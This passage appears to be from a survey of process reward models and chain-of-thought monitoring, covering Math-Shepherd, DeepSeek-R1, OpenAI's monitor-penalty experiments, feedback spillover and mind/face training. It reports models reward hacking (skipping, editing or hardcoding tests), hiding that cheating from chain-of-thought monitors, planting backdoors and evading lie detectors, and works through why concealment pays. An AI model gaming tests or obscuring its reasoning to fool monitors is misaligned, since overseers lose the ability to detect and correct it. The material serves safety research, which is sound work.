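Step labels are expensive because the labeller has to understand the solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the labeller with a second model, the completer, which continues the solution eight times from a given step. The step's soft label is the share of these continuations that reach the right answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise.

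Suppose eight continuations follow the step in solution B that gives the hypotenuse as 16. Seven use that value and answer 33, while one corrects it to 13 and answers 30. The step's soft label is 0.125, but its hard label is 1, so a false step counts as good. Peiyi Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels because these were easier to fit into an ordinary language-model pipeline.

Unlike Lightman's team, Math-Shepherd used its process reward model to train the generator, giving it a reward at the end of each step. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an outcome reward model instead, it reached 81.8% and 31.3%, about two points lower on each.

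Part of the safety argument doesn't apply to these labels, because nobody has approved the steps. The labels measure whether a step leads to a good result, so the feedback is still based on outcomes. They could also be wrong when the prompt contains a cue. If the prompt includes a professor's correct answer, the completer can copy it after almost any step, so irrelevant and even false steps would get good labels.

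Researchers have also obtained step labels from language-model judges and formal proof checking. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) reports an earlier finding that a judge model produces better labels than sampled continuations do. However, a judge can make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the steps. *LeanPRM* (2026) checks steps in the proof language Lean and uses the results to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. These labels depend on each step being translated accurately into Lean.

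### Why DeepSeek turned away from process rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* lists process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts. DeepSeek knew the method well, since several of Peiyi Wang's co-authors worked there. It gives three objections:

- **Steps are hard to define.** A line of algebra is a natural unit, but general reasoning has no obvious equivalent.
- **Steps are hard to judge.** Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
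- **The model learns to exploit the PRM.** DeepSeek says that this is inevitable once a model-based PRM supplies the reward, and that retraining the PRM costs more computation and complicates the whole process.

DeepSeek still found PRMs useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but judged their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning too small to justify the extra computation. It gives no measurements from these trials and says its failures don't prove the approach can't work. The *Math-Shepherd* results show that step rewards can help in a short run with a small model. DeepSeek's objection concerns much longer training, which gives a model more opportunity to exploit the PRM's weaknesses.

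### Process rewards in 2026

Recent research supports the worry about exploitation. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but incorrect steps, partly because their training data contains too many correct steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on PRM scores can exploit such systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites evidence that PRMs usually fail to generalise to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH, and that on these harder problems they do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step.

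Steps are also harder to reward when an agent takes them. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, a single action often isn't clearly right or wrong, so developers have to estimate its value from the eventual result. For example, a coding agent that opens a test file may be looking for a bug or for answers to hardcode.

Many researchers now give the PRM a smaller role. *Recycling Failures* (2026) describes ranking solutions after training as the standard use, but uses PRMs to find the wrong steps in failed attempts so that the model can learn from the rest. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) uses process scores to discard training examples in which good reasoning leads to a wrong answer or bad reasoning leads to a correct one. Posterior GRPO, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), adds a reward for good reasoning about code only when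 the program is correct.

These designs limit what a model can gain from steps that look good to the PRM, because such steps earn nothing extra if the result is wrong. But the designs depend on a reliable check of the result. A hardcoded date function passes its three visible tests, so it would count as correct under a reward like Posterior GRPO's, and the agent would earn extra for a chain that describes the general calculation.

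No large developer appears to have published an account of training a leading model with process rewards in 2026. Researchers are actively studying these rewards, but it is unknown how much they shape the models people use.

### Correct steps that do no work

A PRM scores steps on whether they are correct, not on whether they helped produce the answer. Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 24 and mentions that a professor got 408, which is right. The model writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that the total is 408. Every step deserves a high score. But the text and the score would be the same if the model had copied 408 from the prompt and written the arithmetic to justify it. Uesato and colleagues warn that the written steps don't necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the network's activations. Changing 68 to 78 and checking whether the answer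 changes could help show whether it depended on the written sum.

A faithful step can also get a low score. "The professor got 408, so I'll answer 408 without checking" may be an accurate report, but a labeller checking for sound mathematics would mark it as unreasonable. The model would score higher by writing out the multiplication, whether or not it used the multiplication to get its answer. Penalising such honest statements can teach a model to conceal what it is doing. Rewarding disclosure avoids this problem by comparing the chain with the model's behaviour on another prompt, as Hase and Potts do, whereas a PRM is given only one prompt and one chain.

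Step rewards are more helpful when the cue is wrong. If the professor says that Mars has the shortest day, a PRM trained on enough astronomy will give a low score to the claim that small, light planets turn faster. The model will also score badly if it openly defers to her, so it gets the most reward by reasoning correctly to Jupiter. If it learns to do that, its reasoning becomes more faithful because the cue no longer influences it, as with bias-augmented consistency training.

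### When step rewards could improve faithfulness

Step rewards are most likely to help on tasks the model can't do without writing out its working. In Xin's puzzle about swapped boxes, models needed to write out the arrangements to solve longer problems, so a reward for correct arrangements would probably improve the text that determines the answer. On an easy science question, the same kind of reward might only improve the justification for an answer the model already had.

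Rewarding correct steps could also help where a flawed step suggests that the answer came from somewhere else. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) studies solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. By asking models for their answers directly, the researchers linked the most serious flaw, "Miracle Steps", to recalling an answer and bypassing the reasoning, though they acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational. They then trained with a reward that scores the whole chain against a rubric written for each problem. This reduces the reward for jumping to a remembered answer, but a model could still earn the reward by remembering the answer and writing a better derivation.

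Another approach rewards agreement between the reasoning and the final response. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a model that sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it had enough evidence to answer, then refused to answer, claiming it had found none. The researchers added a reward for reasoning that supports the final response. This targets a visible contradiction, which the model can fix by changing either the response or the reasoning.

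*GRACE* (2026) measures a gain in a different kind of faithfulness: whether each step agrees with the documents in the prompt. When Qwen3-1.7B was rewarded only for task performance, it got better at the task, but its faithfulness score fell from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a PRM trained to recognise unsupported steps improved both, with similar results for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Two models other than the PRM judged the results, so the gain wasn't limited to the grader used in training. The result shows that step rewards can stop a model from inventing evidence, but not that the model used the evidence it cited.

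A reward that uses more than the text gives stronger evidence about the source of the answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to detect when the model has committed to an answer. The paper calls reasoning written after that point "theater" and uses the probe to filter rewards during training. Theater fell by 11% to 100% across four subject areas and two model architectures, and independent judges supported the result. Rewarding shorter chains instead made theater worse on a coding benchmark. Unlike a PRM, the probe can distinguish two identical chains if the model settled on its answer earlier in one. But it measures only when the model commits, so a model that defers to the professor at the last moment without mentioning her could still pass.

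To test directly how ordinary step rewards affect faithfulness, researchers could train one copy of a model on results alone and another on both results and steps, then compare the two on editing and cue tests. The test problems would need to include some that the model can solve without a chain of thought and some that it can't, because the rewards might make reasoning more faithful only on the harder ones. No such comparison appears to have been published for a current reasoning model.

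## When rewards on reasoning teach concealment

A grader that reads a model's reasoning can look for bad intentions as well as bad steps. If a coding agent writes that it plans to cheat, a developer can reduce its reward for writing that. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested the effect of this penalty. They first used a monitor only to watch one model during training, and then included its verdict in another model's reward.

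### A monitor that only watched

The first model was OpenAI's most advanced at the time, from the same family as o1 and o3-mini. It had to add features to a code repository until all the unit tests passed. The monitor was GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer, prompted to look for hacked or skipped tests.

During training, the model found two hacks that worked in nearly every environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other skipped the tests. Both left recognisable text in the code, so the team could count them with a simple search and check how many the monitor had flagged. One version of the monitor saw only the model's actions and outputs, while the other also saw its chain of thought.

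| What the monitor saw | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flags that matched one of the two hacks. It understates the monitor's accuracy, because the monitor also flagged other kinds of cheating. For example, it caught the model decompiling a reference solution left in the environment and reading expected values out of a test file while the program ran.

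The reasoning helped so much because the model stated its plans openly, sometimes writing "Let's hack". The monitor flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them. After they fixed the bugs that allowed the two hacks, the rate of hacking fell sharply.

The 95% covers only two hacks, both simple enough for a text search to find. A hack that neither the monitor nor the researchers noticed would not appear in the figures. The researchers came across few hacks that the monitor had missed, but they did not look systematically.

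### The monitor's verdict as a reward

In the second experiment, the team trained a less advanced model on similar tasks and deliberately made cheating easy. The prompt told the model not to edit the tests, but the environment let it. The team counted a solution as cheating if it passed the tests as edited by the model but failed the original tests. This measure misses hardcoded answers, but the team found on inspection that editing the tests was the hack the model learned most easily.

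When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, it cheated more and more as training went on, and it wrote about the cheating in its chains of thought. GPT-4o, reading the chains of thought without the actions, caught almost every cheat by halfway through training.

The team then trained a model that earned the reward only if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. Throughout training, this model wrote more genuine solutions and cheated less than the first one. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the share of cheats the monitor caught fell to nearly zero. In the example OpenAI published, a reader can't tell from the chain that the model is about to disable a test.

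The effect of this pressure changed during training, which matters for anyone considering using a small amount of it. Baker and colleagues compared the penalised model with a gentler use of the same monitor, in which the ordinary model tried each task up to 32 times until the monitor accepted an attempt. Early in training, the penalised model produced more genuine solutions than the filtered one and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, the rate at which it cheated with the monitor's acceptance began to climb quickly, while the filtered model's stayed low. But midway through training, the ordinary model often used all 32 attempts without producing anything the monitor would accept.

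The Python model that Anwar and colleagues trained with a monitor's reward also hacked less at first and then learned to hide it.

Ought had called process supervision "safety by construction". Baker and colleagues point out that including a monitor's judgment of a model's reasoning in the reward is a form of process supervision, yet in this case it made the reasoning harder to see.

### Why concealment pays

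An invented example shows the incentive. Suppose a model earns 1 for passing the tests and loses 1 if the monitor flags its chain of thought, so that its expected reward is

$$E[R] = P(\text{pass}) - \lambda\, P(\text{flag}), \qquad \lambda = 1$$

It can work honestly, take a shortcut and say so, or take the same shortcut silently. The monitor never flags honest work.

| Strategy | Passes | Flagged | Reward without a monitor | Reward with the penalty |
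|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 30% | 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Open shortcut | 100% | 90% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Silent shortcut | 95% | 5% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Silent shortcut, where silence makes the task harder | 20% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Without a monitor, the open shortcut earns the most. The model learns to cheat, but it gains nothing by hiding it. The penalty makes the open shortcut worse than honest work, as the developer intended, but it also makes the silent shortcut worth three times as much as honest work. (Baker's reward was all or nothing instead of a subtraction, but with these figures it gives almost the same values.)

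Changing the size of the penalty doesn't help much. The silent shortcut gets a higher reward than the open one once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.06, but honest work gets a higher reward than the silent shortcut only when $\lambda$ exceeds 13. With a penalty that large, wrongly flagging 3% of honest work would cancel the reward for honest work.

The same figures may help explain why a penalty can work at first. Suppose 1,000 early attempts include 500 honest ones, 490 open shortcuts and 10 silent ones. The average reward is 0.21. Training strengthens whatever scores above average, so honest work (0.30) becomes more common than open shortcuts (0.10), and the developer sees the model improve. Silent attempts are too rare to have much effect at the start, but their share grows much faster because each scores 0.69 above the average, compared with 0.09 for an honest one. Baker and colleagues didn't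 test this explanation, though it fits the order in which the improvement and the concealment appeared.

### Reasoning that the task requires

In the last row of the table, the silent shortcut earns 0.15 because the model can't carry it out well without writing out its reasoning. Honest work therefore earns the most, even though the monitor is no better than before.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, distinguish two reasons why a model's reasoning might appear in its chain of thought. The model may be unable to do the task without writing its reasoning down (necessity), or it may tend to write it down even when it doesn't need to (propensity). Necessity comes from how transformers, the standard design for language models, compute. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only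 if the model writes it as text and reads it again. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought.

Disabling a test takes no planning, so a model can stop writing "Let's hack" and still do it almost as well. It also needs no written reasoning to copy the professor's hint or to write a date function with three hardcoded cases. A penalty can therefore easily remove remarks about these actions. The arrangements of boxes in Xin's puzzle are harder to remove, because the model gets the answer wrong without them.

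Baker and colleagues therefore expect complicated hacks to be harder to hide than the simple ones they studied. A separate OpenAI study tested how well models can control the form of their reasoning when told to. Control got worse as the models reasoned for longer, which is consistent with that expectation. Larger models had better control, but OpenAI thinks this ability is unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at present.

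This protection has limits. Korbak and colleagues concede that a chain could contain the reasoning a hard task requires and still leave out the incriminating part. A model planning difficult sabotage may have to write out the technical steps but not their purpose. Some dangerous actions may also need little reasoning. What a model has to write down depends on its ability. If a stronger model could complete the silent shortcut in the last row 40% of the time instead of 20%, the shortcut would earn 0.35, again more than honest work, even if the task and monitor stayed the same.

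### Concealment on tasks outside the training

A 2026 experiment with two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, suggests that a model that learns to hide behaviour its developer penalised can also hide behaviour the developer didn't penalise.

The models answered multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as the grader's scores for each option or the user's own belief. The researchers told the models to ignore this information but rewarded answers that used it. Another language model read each chain of thought and applied a penalty if it revealed that the model had used the information. The researchers used four kinds of question, trained on three at a time and tested on the fourth. They also tested the models on medical questions in which the user held a dangerous false belief.

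On the kinds of question used in training, the models followed the leaked information almost every time, and the monitor flagged almost none of their chains. On unseen kinds, including the medical questions, the models kept exploiting the leaked information, and the detection rate stayed near zero. Penalizing only the summary after the chain had a similar effect, which fits the finding in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* that training pressure on outputs can also affect the reasoning.

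These results show that concealment can carry over to new tasks, but not how often. The published graphs show the clearest of four runs. When the researchers wrote the leaked information into the question as ordinary prose instead of setting it apart with markers, Qwen3-8B's concealment carried over in two of the four cases and not cleanly in the others. None of the questions required written reasoning, so the model's mentions of the leaked information were again passing remarks. Even so, a developer who penalises chains of thought for citing a professor has reason to check afterwards whether the model still admits to hardcoding tests.

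### When pressure did less harm

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a post that argues for being more open to this kind of training, collects several experiments with better results.

In one, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to solve programming problems while planting a backdoor, a hidden flaw that an attacker could exploit. When the reward depended on only one monitor, which read either the finished code or the reasoning, the model learned to get past it. When the reward depended on both monitors, the model could no longer use its reasoning to plant better backdoors without alerting the reasoning monitor. The researchers had deliberately tried to produce hidden reasoning and failed. But a good backdoor takes planning, so the task was closer to the last row of the table than to Baker's edited tests. The researchers also don't treat the result as a reason to train against reasoning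 monitors in real training runs, which use far more computation.

Two studies from the research organisation FAR AI used detectors that read a model's internal activations instead of its text. In the first, according to the post, models trained against a weak lie detector learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. Models became honest when the detector was sufficiently accurate, or when the penalty for drifting from an honest starting point was strong enough. The second, *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026), used a coding environment where models learn to hardcode test cases without encouragement. The post reports that some models learned to fool the detectors there, but that combining strong enough penalties for deception and drift produced honest ones. Neither study rewarded or penalised written reasoning, but the incentive to evade detection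 is similar.

In the invented example, the reward for silent shortcuts depends heavily on the monitor's accuracy. If the monitor flagged 70% of them instead of 5%, they would earn 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25, which is less than honest work earns. Silent shortcuts would earn less than honest work whenever the monitor flagged more than 65% of them.

The post also reports Josh Levy's related criticism of Baker's experiment. The monitor read only the chain of thought, so the model could hide a cheat by leaving it out of its reasoning and still carry it out. A monitor that also saw the edited tests might have made honest work the easier option. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that hacks this simple could succeed only because the monitor didn't see the model's actions, and say they withheld the actions to study pressure on the reasoning by itself.

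This is a fair objection to treating near-zero detection as typical, but a weaker argument for training against a fuller monitor. In their first experiment, the monitor that saw only actions caught the two hacks 60% of the time, with no training pressure to evade it. At that rate, silent shortcuts in the invented example would earn 0.35 and still come out slightly ahead. Actions also become harder to judge as the code gets longer and more complicated, which is when a developer most needs the reasoning.

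OpenAI discovered that some graders had seen models' reasoning by mistake, but its measure of monitorability had stayed fairly constant. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes this as moderately strong evidence against serious damage to monitorability.

### The case for some pressure

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that all training optimises an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. His post is about training on a model's internals, but it applies the point to reasoning as well. Developers reward answers that look good to a judge, even though this too can teach a model to produce bad answers that look good. Nanda sees no fundamental reason to allow training on outputs but forbid it on internals, and thinks the question depends on facts that nobody has established yet. Some goals,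 such as acting for the right reasons, may also be easier to specify with access to the model's internal process.

Korbak and colleagues mostly argue for protecting monitorability, but they don't rule out this view. They say process supervision might make models reason more safely and might let developers supervise tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. In their view, a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for much better behaviour. They also warn that an unconditional commitment to preserving today's chains of thought could rule out useful safety methods.

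Developers also have commercial reasons to shape the reasoning. Baker and colleagues mention two of them:

- **Showing it to users.** The text then has to comply with usage policies, and a chain may contain dangerous information before the model decides to refuse. A separate model can write a summary for users, which leaves the original alone.
- **Reducing its cost.** Long chains are slow and expensive, but shorter ones give a monitor less to read. No summary gets round this problem, so a developer may have to accept a slower or slightly weaker model. Baker and colleagues call this cost a "monitorability tax".

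Developers can act on a monitor's findings without penalising the model. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests having a language model describe the misbehaviour in general terms, turning the description into a principle, and training the model on examples of reasoning that follows it. Developers can also fix the environment, as OpenAI did with its two hacks, or discard the flagged attempts. The post predicts that such methods will teach less concealment than a direct penalty, but it offers no experiment comparing how much concealment each teaches.

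Using the detector to choose between finished models differs from training against it. The post summarises an argument by Matt MacDermott in which 10 of 100 ways of training a model produce a well-behaved one, and a test passes 90% of the well-behaved models and fails 90% of the others. If the developer trains all 100 and keeps only those that pass, 9 good models and 9 bad ones remain, so the chance that a given model is good rises from 10% to 50%. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, and there is an easy way to pass it without behaving well, all 100 models learn to pass and the chance stays at 10%.

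This argument depends mostly on the assumption that there is an easy way to pass, which held in Baker's experiment but may not have held in Anthropic's. Repeated selection also brings back a little of the pressure, because each round favours whatever the detector misses. Baker and colleagues had the same worry about fixing only the bugs their monitor found, although they saw no sign of harm.

### Why the damage is hard to see

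In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the strictest position, arguing that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the method they use to find out what the model is doing. Otherwise, he says, they would lose sight of misbehaviour where they most need to see it.

Suppose that in the invented example all 1,000 attempts begin as open shortcuts, and the monitor flags 900 of them. After training with the penalty, it flags 50. That is the expected number if the model has switched to silent shortcuts, but also if it has become honest and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest work. The silent model passes more tests, which a developer could mistake for progress. Baker and colleagues could tell the two outcomes apart because they had built tasks where they could detect cheating by other means. They note that with such a measure for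 every task, a developer could stop training before the concealment began and keep the early gains, but no one has such a measure for complicated hacks in varied environments.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* adds that ordinary training to look good can hide many problems without removing them. Developers might then take bad behaviour for a mistake because the chain of thought showed no sign of intent. If they began a later model's training with those chains of thought, it could inherit some of the concealment.

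Bronson Schoen's reply to Nanda starts from this difficulty. He thinks keeping at least one detector out of training matters more than which part of the model it monitors. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can in principle check the internals. After training on the internals, there may be no deeper level left to check. He also objects that companies treat a technique as harmless until someone proves that it causes concealment, when they should have to show that it doesn't.

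Nanda answers that "internals" covers many different things, so other detectors may still work if training breaks one kind. That is plausible, but those detectors would need testing too. For now, as Nanda grants, written reasoning has a practical advantage as the detector to keep out of training, because it is easy to read and clearly useful, while the tools for reading internals have so far proved less useful.

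The published advice is less strict than Mowshowitz's rule. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommends against strong pressure on the chain of thought and advises "extreme caution" even with light pressure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asks developers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) to prefer not to train reasoning to "look nice", all else being equal. Both leave developers to judge when the benefit is large enough, and a developer who makes that judgement with the same monitor that supplied the reward cannot tell whether it was right.

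## Keeping rewards on outputs from shaping the reasoning

The simplest way to avoid teaching concealment is to apply rewards and penalties only to the output, not to the chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues argue that an ungraded chain, like the model's internal activations, can contain things that the rewards discourage in the output, such as an intention to cheat. They ask developers to consider the effect on monitorability before grading reasoning.

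The drawback is that training doesn't correct bad reasoning. If the coding agent writes that it will hardcode three dates, the developer can't lower the reward for that plan. The model that wrote "there are 2 days in a day" but got the right number of face masks still gets its full reward.

Ungraded reasoning may also become harder to read, because a reward for results doesn't favour clear English. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models trained on outcomes drifted away from clear English. They don't recommend for or against showing users the chain of thought, because users could report problems in it, but showing it also adds to the pressure to grade it.

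### How a penalty on the output reaches the chain

Leaving the chain of thought ungraded protects it only if training on the output does not affect it. In *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, Jacob Drori, Luke Marks and colleagues show that rewards or penalties placed only on the output can change the reasoning substantially, an effect they call feedback spillover.

Suppose a model earns a task reward $T$ for a right answer and a penalty $S$ (zero or negative) if its final output mentions the professor. The grader never sees the chain. For a prompt $p$, the model writes a chain $c$ and then an output $o$, and the log-probability of the whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of these two parts. The policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the weights $\theta$, therefore has two terms as well:

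$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(T+S)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c \mid p)\big]}_{\text{reasoning term}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(T+S)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o \mid p, c)\big]}_{\text{output term}}$$

The penalty appears in the reasoning term even though it was computed from the output alone, because the output depends on the chain. In an invented example, the professor is always right, so following her adds 1 to the reward, and mentioning her in the output subtracts 1. The model mentions her in its output 80% of the time after a chain that discusses her openly, and 10% of the time after a chain that doesn't. Open chains therefore get an average reward of 0.2, and the other kind 0.9. If the model writes each kind half the time, the overall average is 0.55. Open chains fall below that, so training makes them rarer. Drori and colleagues call this conditional feedback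 spillover.

The output term contributes differently, through what they call parametric feedback spillover. It trains the model to leave the professor out of its outputs by changing $\theta$, the same weights that generate the chain, so the model may avoid the subject in the chain too. Korbak and colleagues had predicted this effect for models trained to score well with a preference model. In one of the team's early trials, a small model had to work out which objects would set off a detector, and the team penalised the word "detector" in its explanation of the answer. In some runs, the word also disappeared from the chain.

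### Mind and face, and reward targeting

To keep the reward on outputs from changing the weights that produce the chain of thought, a developer can use two models with separate weights. One model, the "mind", writes the chain, and the other, the "face", reads it and writes the output. Training the face to sound innocent then does not change how the mind reasons. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed this division under the name "Shoggoth and Face".

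The two-model design still leaves the penalty in the reasoning term. The mind gets a higher reward for a silent chain, because a silent chain makes it easier for the face to write an acceptable output. Reward targeting deals with this by deleting $S$ from the reasoning term. In the invented example, both kinds of chain then get a reward of 1, so the update favours neither.

| Training | Reward that trains the chain | Reward that trains the output | Shared weights? |
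|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary output penalty | $T+S$ | $T+S$ | Yes |
| Mind and face | $T+S$ | $T+S$ | No |
| Reward targeting | $T$ | $T+S$ | Yes |
| Both remedies | $T$ | $T+S$ | No |

With both remedies, the update for the mind's weights $m$ and the face's weights $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[T\,\nabla_m\log\pi_m(c \mid p)\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[(T+S)\,\nabla_f\log\pi_f(o \mid p, c)\big]$$

Reward targeting takes almost no compute, but the developer has to be able to separate the task reward from the penalty. This is easy when a program checks the answer and another grader checks the wording, and much harder when a single preference model gives one score for both.

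Mind and face needs memory for two models, and the face has to process all the earlier text when it takes over. Total computation should at most double, since a developer could run both models at every step. Without any optimisation, the team's runs took about 30% longer. A smaller face would reduce the added time. Some companies already run part of such a system, because they use a separate model to summarise the reasoning for users.

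### Results in three environments

Drori and colleagues tested the remedies on Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. In each environment, they penalised the output for containing something the model would normally write when reaching a right answer, then checked whether it still appeared in the chain of thought. They never trained against that check.

In the *terminal task*, the model solves a text puzzle and submits its answer by running a Python script that contains the expected answer. The team randomised the expected answer, so solving the puzzle doesn't help and the model can only succeed reliably by reading the script. One version penalised the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. Another used a language model to judge whether the output mentioned reading the script's code.

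In the *derivative task*, the model factors the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8. The penalty applies if the output contains the derivative in fully expanded form. The prompt includes examples that use the product rule, which doesn't require writing the expanded form.

In the *hint task*, the team picked the "correct" answer to each question at random and revealed it in a hint, such as a remark that a professor had given this answer. A judge penalised outputs that mentioned the hint.

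The table gives approximate averages over ten runs. The reward includes the penalty, and each percentage is the share of chains in which the check found the penalised content.

| Environment | Penalty, no remedy | Penalty, both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal, penalised word | Reward 1.0, found in 0% | Reward 1.0, found in 85% |
| Terminal, judge | Reward 0.45, found in 6% | Reward 0.53, found in 21% |
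| Derivatives | High reward, found in almost none | Reward 1.0, found in 26% |
| Hints | High reward, found in few | Reward near 0, found about as often as with no penalty |

Spillover appeared in every environment. With the word penalty, the model kept reading the answer from the script, but the word disappeared from its reasoning. The team says it didn't have to search for settings that produced the effect. Whenever the output penalty fell and the task reward rose, mentions in the chain of thought became rarer.

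Longer training may make the effect stronger. In an earlier version of the terminal task with a smaller model, the team extended one judged run from 10,000 attempts to 40,000. The judge's score for mentions in the chain fell to 0.05, and the model passed 87% of the puzzles, compared with an average of 82.6% in the shorter runs.

Using both remedies undid the damage in the terminal task without lowering reward. However, even without any penalty, the judge found mentions of reading the script in only 17% of chains. The remedies could only restore that low rate, at which a monitor using the same check would still miss most of the cheating.

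In the derivative experiment, the penalised behaviour is writing the expanded derivative, so a model that leaves it out has stopped that behaviour. The team accepts that this isn't obfuscation, but it is still evidence that a penalty on the output can change which method the model writes out in its reasoning. The remedies brought back most of the original method.

The remedies did not help in the hint task. Together they kept the hint visible in the chain, but the reward fell almost to zero. Each remedy alone kept more of the reward but less of the disclosure. A reward near zero could mean that the answers were wrong or that the outputs still mentioned the hint, and a developer would need to know which before trying to fix it. According to the paper's abstract, the remedies improve on regular training in both monitorability and task performance, but this holds in only two of the three environments.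 The exception is the hint task, which of the three most resembles the cue tests researchers use to measure faithfulness.

These findings are consistent with the evidence that models have trouble hiding reasoning they need. Most of the material that disappeared from the chains was material the model didn't need, such as a remark that it was reading the script. In other cases, the model named one method in its chain when it had clearly used another.

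### What the mind learns from a dishonest face

Separating the models keeps the chain informative by letting the face be less than honest, which worries some researchers. The forum writer abramdemski, in *Why Don’t We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, points out that training rewards the mind for thoughts that help a deceptive face, even though no one trains the mind itself to deceive. If the developer later discards the face and trains the mind to behave well, some of its skill at helping the face deceive may survive without showing in the chain. He likes the design as a science experiment but doubts that it makes sense as a safety method for deployed systems.

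Reward targeting partly addresses this objection, because the mind is not rewarded for the face passing the output check and so has no direct incentive to plan for that. The objection still applies wherever deception can raise the task reward itself, for example when $T$ is a user's rating of the answer.

abramdemski also asks what a developer would do with a chain that reveals deception. Having promised not to train on it, the developer can throw the model away or, more realistically, make excuses for it. But he grants that a lie detector that works only sometimes is better than none. One option he suggests is to keep only the honest examples and train a new system on those, which would apply a mild selection pressure of its own.

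The paraphraser in his title is a third model that rewords the chain before the face reads it. This should remove any private code between the mind and the face, because such a code would depend on exact wording. It works only if the paraphraser varies the wording enough and the mind can't steer it with unusual text.

### Reasoning inherited from earlier models

Even if graders never see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, a developer can still shape it beforehand. Many developers first fine-tune the model on reasoning written by earlier models, and the new model learns to imitate that reasoning word for word, including its omissions.

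The post *open weight training practices and implications for cot* reviews what developers of open-weight models have published about their training practices. Nearly all of them fine-tune on selected reasoning. DeepSeek removed chains with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code from its data for DeepSeek-R1. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed chains that showed guesswork, were incomprehensible or disagreed with the final answer.

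Some of these filters could remove honest chains. For example, a filter could reject the chain that openly defers to the professor for looking like guesswork or contradicting its answer, while a chain that argues smoothly for Mars would pass. Suppose 100 chains follow the professor and 40 of them say so. If the filter removes half of those 40 and none of the others, the share of chains that admit deferring falls from 40% to 25% without any reward. A filter that also checks for correct answers would remove both kinds of chain here, but it wouldn't help when the professor is right or when the tests accept hardcoded dates. The post raises this possibility as an open question and doesn't measure it experimentally.

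Damage to a model's reasoning can also pass to later models trained on its outputs, and so persist after the original cause is gone. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on outputs from previous ones, whose reasoning may have changed in ways that OpenAI staff would find very hard to discover afterwards. A reader's comment on Redwood's review adds that fine-tuning on chains of thought could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, even if the source model was perfectly monitorable. The reader is unsure how much this matters, since a model trained without such data might instead reason in the style of ordinary outputs, which is no more faithful.

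Many of these developers also train on people's preferences after the reasoning stage, often without reporting whether the reward model's input includes the chain. If it does, they are grading the reasoning directly, as the post says MiniMax did heavily with its M1 model. Otherwise, spillover is still possible because the same weights produce the chain and the output. Korbak and colleagues describe a subtler version in which people who can see the chain while they rate answers may let it affect their ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings can then carry the preference into later training, even if its input never includes a chain.

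### Thinking in the output field

Reward targeting and two-model designs both assume that the model reasons in the text reserved for reasoning, but models don't always do this. A coding agent may write a brief chain of thought, then work through the problem in the messages it writes between commands. Those messages are part of the output, so any penalty on outputs applies directly to the reasoning in them. In the notation above, that reasoning is part of $o$, so removing $S$ from the reasoning term doesn't protect it.

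In an appendix to Redwood Research's post on Anthropic's training, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that this largely explains why, in his view, Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain than OpenAI's do. He thinks Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against reasoning in the chain, mainly because the models don't distinguish strongly between the thinking field and the output, and sometimes think in the output, rather than because graders sometimes saw the chain by mistake. He also finds it plausible that the fine-tuning data contains examples where a model has clearly reasoned about something without writing the reasoning down, and that this habit spreads.

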